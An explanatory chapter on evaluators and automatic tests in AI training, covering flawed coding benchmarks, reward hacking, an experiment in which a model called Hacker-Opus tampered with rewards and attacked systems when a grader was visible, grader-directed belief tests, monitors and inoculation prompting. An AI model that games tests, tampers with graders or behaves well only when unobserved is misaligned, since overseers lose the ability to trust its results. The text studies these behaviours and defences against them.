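A strong outside critic can also do worse than a generator trained to correct itself. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed pictures from an image model and asked for up to three edits. Of 163 pictures that did not match the request, it accepted 67 unchanged, and only 45 (28%) ended up correct. A version of the image model trained to inspect and repair its own pictures corrected 65%. Rajasekaran's preference for a separate evaluator therefore applies to developers who can only write prompts, and may not hold for those who can train the generator.

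### When an evaluator is worth its cost

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran looked for parts of the system that the stronger model no longer needed. An earlier attempt to cut many parts at once had lowered performance without showing which ones mattered, so Rajasekaran now changed one part at a time. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The division into stages turned out to be unnecessary, so the evaluator now tested the application after the generator had finished building it, instead of after every stage.

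Rajasekaran then asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. Building it took about four hours and cost $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less helpful with musical taste because Claude can't hear.

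These findings were useful, but the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 already handled reliably. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for only when the generator can't do the task reliably alone.

The customer-service experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why. A verifier running on the same model as the agent read the last few messages of each conversation and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), for less than one cent per task. They calculate the loss per accepted error at which an added component pays for itself:

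$$L^*=\frac{\Delta C-V\,\Delta P}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the added cost, $V$ the value of a success, $\Delta P$ the increase in the success rate, and $\Delta F$ the reduction in the share of tasks that end with an accepted error. This leaves out the cost of rejecting correct work. If $q$ is the share of results that are wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting one, $W$ the cost of rejecting a correct result and $c$ the cost of the check, then this verifier is worth using when

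$$0.61\,q\,L > 0.17\,(1-q)\,W + c$$

Here $c$ is so small that it hardly matters. If 60% of results are wrong, the verifier is worth using as long as accepting an error does more than about a fifth as much harm as rejecting correct work. If the agent improves until only 5% are wrong, and the verifier's error rates stay the same, accepting an error must do more than five times as much harm as rejecting correct work. The same verifier therefore becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves, unless accepted errors are very harmful. In a system like Anthropic's, $c$ is also far from negligible, because each check involves operating a live application.

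Anthropic has since turned the approach into a product feature. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a developer writes a rubric, and a grader with a separate context window (the text a model can see at one time) tells the agent which criteria it failed. This separation keeps the agent's implementation choices from influencing the grader. Inventive HQ reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, the feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That pattern fits Rajasekaran's conclusion, though the figures don't separate the effects of an independent grader, a written rubric and extra attempts.

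## Automatic tests as graders: coding models that learned to cheat

Automatic tests are faster and cheaper to run than an evaluator that operates a live application. As with a formal proof checker, persuasive wording doesn't affect their results. Developers can also produce thousands of them, so tests have become a standard evaluator for training coding models.

The training tasks often come from real software projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how the team makes them. When a programmer fixes a bug in an open-source project, the proposed change (a pull request) often includes both the fix and new tests for it. The team separates the two, restores the project to its state before the fix, and gives the generator a description of the bug. The generator earns the reward if its code passes the tests. Before using a task, the team confirms that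 the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the programmer's fix.

This shows only that the tests can distinguish the broken program from one particular repair. The generator may write thousands of other versions, and the tests can be wrong about any of them. If the tests check a sorting function on three lists, a program that stores those three sorted lists will pass. Good code will fail if the tests check for something that isn't in the task description. A coding agent often has access to files and the internet, so it may also be able to alter the tests or look up the answer.

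### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified, for years the main benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 tasks made from pull requests. Three engineers checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

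In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the task description. For example, one pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

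The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 tasks), so a model relying only on the descriptions would have been unlikely to score much above 84%. The record was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, apparently remembering it from the project's release notes. Success on such a task is therefore a useful warning that a model has seen the answer or found a shortcut.

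OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers classified 249 as broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers cited most often was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete work could pass.

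The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Looking up answers also inflates scores. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on this benchmark came from retrieving a known fix.

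### What an impossible task teaches

In a benchmark, a bad test produces a misleading score. In training, it changes the generator, and impossible tasks are especially harmful.

Suppose a generator makes eight attempts at a task, and one of them passes by cheating. If four honest attempts also pass, GRPO gives each of the five an advantage of +0.77. If the task is impossible to pass honestly, the cheat is the only success the generator can learn from, and its advantage is +2.65, more than three times as large. This fits the suggestion by Deng and colleagues, described earlier, that hacking takes over more easily when few correct answers compete with it.

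### Four rewards for coding agents

The Qwen team judges evaluators by whether developers can use them cheaply at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and how reliable they remain when a generator is trained against them. Tests are cheap to use at scale but capture only a small part of what users want. The team tried four kinds of reward on different kinds of work.

| Evaluator | Type of work | Reported result |
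|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor that reviews the agent's actions | Bug repairs | Passes without detected cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Judge that uses the page in a browser | Web pages | Score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Reactions of users | Everyday programming | Gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 points on one |
| Agent that inspects the whole program | Large projects | Training examples it selected worked better than random ones |

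We can't rank the evaluators from these results, because each result comes from a different task and comparison. But they support the team's view that tests alone are not enough.

For web pages, the team first used judges that evaluated screenshots and source code. One group ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Training depends on individual comparisons, so the accurate ranking did not make these judges suitable for training. Generators trained with such judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge given recordings of the page in use led to better results on test prompts, and code length stayed stable.

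The user reactions came from senior engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation, recording whether the user seemed satisfied and whether any complaint was fair. Excluding opening requests, only 3.5% of the rounds were positive and 20.0% were negative, since satisfied engineers usually move on to the next request. The team considers this feedback relatively hard to game because users care about whether the code is useful. ChatGPT's sycophantic update is a reason to doubt this, although engineers can test a program by running it, and a plan for a cereal cafe can't be checked as quickly.

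The team also examined which kinds of cheating earned rewards. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests, compared with 72.3% of those where the agent had retrieved an existing solution and 41.5% of those where it had tampered with the software that runs the tests. The team concludes that its earlier security work had made tampering less rewarding. That may be right, but an agent is more likely to tamper when it is stuck, so the low pass rate could instead reflect harder tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task, as OpenAI did in its search for the goblins, would help separate the two explanations.

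### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

A coding model that special-cases a test has written one bad program. The bigger worry is that rewarding such behaviour thousands of times will teach the model something more general. Anthropic tested this by training a model on some of its own worst environments. (An environment combines a task, the tools for doing it and the evaluator.)

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes how the company chose 80 real training environments that a model had hacked during at least one earlier run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The company then used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus, one of its larger models, on all of them. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

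On impossible tasks, Hacker-Opus hacked 97% of the time. In simulated security exercises, it left its test environment without permission and attacked other systems, including those of outside companies, to find the answers. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the exercises affected no real systems. Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward and give dangerous advice if a grader would approve. Before this training, it had launched no unauthorised attacks in the same exercises, and none of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

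When no grader was visible, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved. It refused to help ordinary users with violent plans and declined invitations to escape human control. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and placed a visible grader in its environment, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. The model also correctly identified its own cheating when asked to assess it.

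This pattern makes sense because the 80 training environments had different loopholes. No single trick would have worked in all of them, but working out what the grader checks and then satisfying it would have. That strategy is useless in a conversation without a grader. A verbal habit like mentioning goblins doesn't depend on a grader, which may be why it spread to answers that its reward had never scored.

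An audit that uses only ordinary conversations would probably miss a model like this. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment rated Hacker-Opus slightly better than the model it started from. Auditors need to include tasks with a visible grader and an available shortcut, and to look at how the model got its result.

In July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. The incident showed how far models might go to influence a score. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the automatic scorer rather than to steal answers.

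Hacker-Opus makes reward hacking a plausible cause of such behaviour, but doesn't establish that it caused any real incident. Anthropic presents the experiment as an indication of what might happen without its protections. But every environment in the experiment was hackable, whereas Anthropic's review of its production environments flagged a little over 10%, some for other faults. A smaller share of hackable environments might have had a much weaker effect. Comparing Hacker-Opus with the model it was trained from also doesn't separate the effect of rewarding cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning. A model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be a better control.

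Anthropic's investigation of its own models' break-ins during security tests supports the same conclusion. One model kept treating the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind this. That reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they progressed, so the training environments apparently did not reward it directly.

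### Broader misalignment in the 2025 study

Anthropic had found a broader effect in November 2025. According to Rogero's summary of the study, a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

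Both experiments used Anthropic's real training environments, but the earlier one first trained the model on synthetic documents about reward hacking. Later work gives some reason to think that these documents mattered. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment without them, in which the model learned to hack but did not become severely misaligned. It also describes the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction of the 2025 study using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, in which the hacking was consistent but the wider misalignment was not.

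One theory is that training changes which character the model portrays. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* argues that the text models learn from contains very few examples of a good AI that cheats on tests, so a model that cheats becomes more likely to act as a bad AI in general. Documents that connect cheating with other bad behaviour would strengthen this effect, while documents about well-meaning AIs that exploit tests might weaken it. The theory explains the 2025 result better than it explains Hacker-Opus, which cheated constantly but still refused harmful requests from ordinary users.

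The two results may also be more similar than they look. In the 2025 study, further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so that model, too, looked better in chat than it was. The starting models also differed, and an Opus-class model from 2026 may distinguish more sharply between being graded and talking to a person. Training the same starting model with and without the documents would show how much they contributed.

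### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Neither Anthropic study directly tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to test because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents written in the style of ordinary text. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same task, which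 the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

The researchers used documents because many of the beliefs were implausible, and a model might not believe them if it read them in a prompt. It might also recognise the prompt as a test. The table shows how often two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Both came from a training run that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training.

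| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint nearly always did what it believed the grader rewarded rather than what the leadership wanted, whether or not that meant being honest. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so it had already been acting much as if the grader rewarded completion. Its promise-keeping in the other condition is less reassuring than it looks, because it believed there that keeping promises would be rewarded.

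The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which style of loop to write. As training progressed, the model increasingly chose the grader's style over that of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, its choices changed comparatively little. If the late checkpoint had simply absorbed documents more easily, it should have become more responsive to them in both cases.

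They then applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, which served as a judge in several earlier experiments. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version that others had trained to hack rewards, the shift was 86 points. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating makes a model pay more attention to graders in general.

The promise experiment involved only one task, and the trend in the coding tests varied from test to test. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early checkpoint much more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the differences between the sets are more informative than the rates themselves. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose. Models can also still recognise the choice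 as a test, as GPT-5.5 did with one such contrast, and it chose the user's style for that reason.

None of these checkpoints was a released product, and later safety training may have changed the behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may only teach a model that graders also reward good conduct. Such a model would pass more alignment tests without becoming more trustworthy when it detects no sign of a grader.

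### Repairing environments

The most direct remedy is to remove the bad tasks. The Qwen team built an agent that explores each task's files, runs commands and decides whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. It found descriptions that referred to private Slack discussions and tests that expected a typing error in the output. On tasks that people had labelled, the agent's F1 scores for judging clarity were above 90%. Judging whether the tests matched the description was harder, and its best score was 81%, when it could see the original repair.

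The tasks that the generator never solved included many more bad ones than the tasks it often solved. Developers who assume that unsolved tasks are just difficult may therefore keep the ones that reward cheating most strongly. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, whose own tests are questionable.

Anthropic carried out a larger repair in April 2026, when it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration, and put those back into use only after repairing them. It also rebuilt its review process. These measures didn't catch every problem, partly because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

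Anthropic believes this work is a major reason its production models behave better than Hacker-Opus. That is plausible, but the company changed several things at about the same time, including its alignment training, and reports no run that isolates the effect of the repairs. It did find that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking.

### Monitoring training

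Developers can only fix loopholes they notice, and a stronger generator may find one that nobody expected. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that reviews everything an agent does during an attempt, including its commands, internet use and file edits. The monitor reduces the reward when it detects that the agent got the answer in a suspicious way. Between training intervals, a second agent looks for new kinds of cheating in recent attempts and adds them to the monitor's list.

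The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. An honest pass is one in which the monitor detected no cheating.

| Benchmark | Honest passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
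| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate (last column) fell on every benchmark, but the number of honest passes rose by half. A developer who looked only at the total would have rejected the monitor. Without the monitor, honest performance collapsed late in training while the pass rate stayed high, which is over-optimisation with the test suite as the proxy.

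However, the same monitor was used both to penalise cheating and to measure it, so any cheating it didn't detect would count as an honest pass. The result would be more convincing if people or a separate monitor reviewed a sample of the final model's successful attempts. Penalising the cheating a monitor detects can also train a model to hide its cheating.

Developers can use a monitor without putting its verdicts into the reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. Rolling back uses extra computing time, but it removes what the model learned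 rather than training the model not to show it. It works best when the problem develops gradually and somebody is monitoring the training.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from cheating that goes undetected during training. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that works only on the tests. They leave this instruction out when they deploy the model.

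Requesting the shortcut in the prompt changes what the reward reinforces. If the prompt forbids a shortcut and the model earns a reward for taking it, training reinforces disobedience as well as the shortcut. If the prompt requests the shortcut, the model is following instructions when it takes it, so training is less likely to make it a model that cheats against people's wishes or, on the theory about characters, a bad AI.

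Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings in which models learned by imitating examples of bad behaviour. With it, the models picked up less of this behaviour without learning substantially less about the task. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, which used reinforcement learning instead, three measures reduced the wider misalignment: inoculation prompting, preventing the hacking, and using more varied safety training.

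The protection is incomplete. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* notes that the inoculated models in that study remained somewhat misaligned and still hacked after training without being asked to. This is unsurprising because the method leaves the reward for hacking in place. Rogero adds that the reasons it works are poorly understood and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other defences. It makes most sense as a backup for loopholes that repairs and monitoring have missed.

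Asking a finished model not to cheat is much less effective. Rogero reproduces a METR test from June 2025 in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. When the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the figure was 95%. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped.

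### How often current models cheat

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which AI agents could hack a reward. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

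The low rates are good evidence that capable coding agents can be trained without frequent cheating. They don't show which remedy worked, and a model could have scored well only because it recognised the scenarios as tests of honesty. Gray Swan's target is very close to 0%, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If the opportunities were independent, an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.
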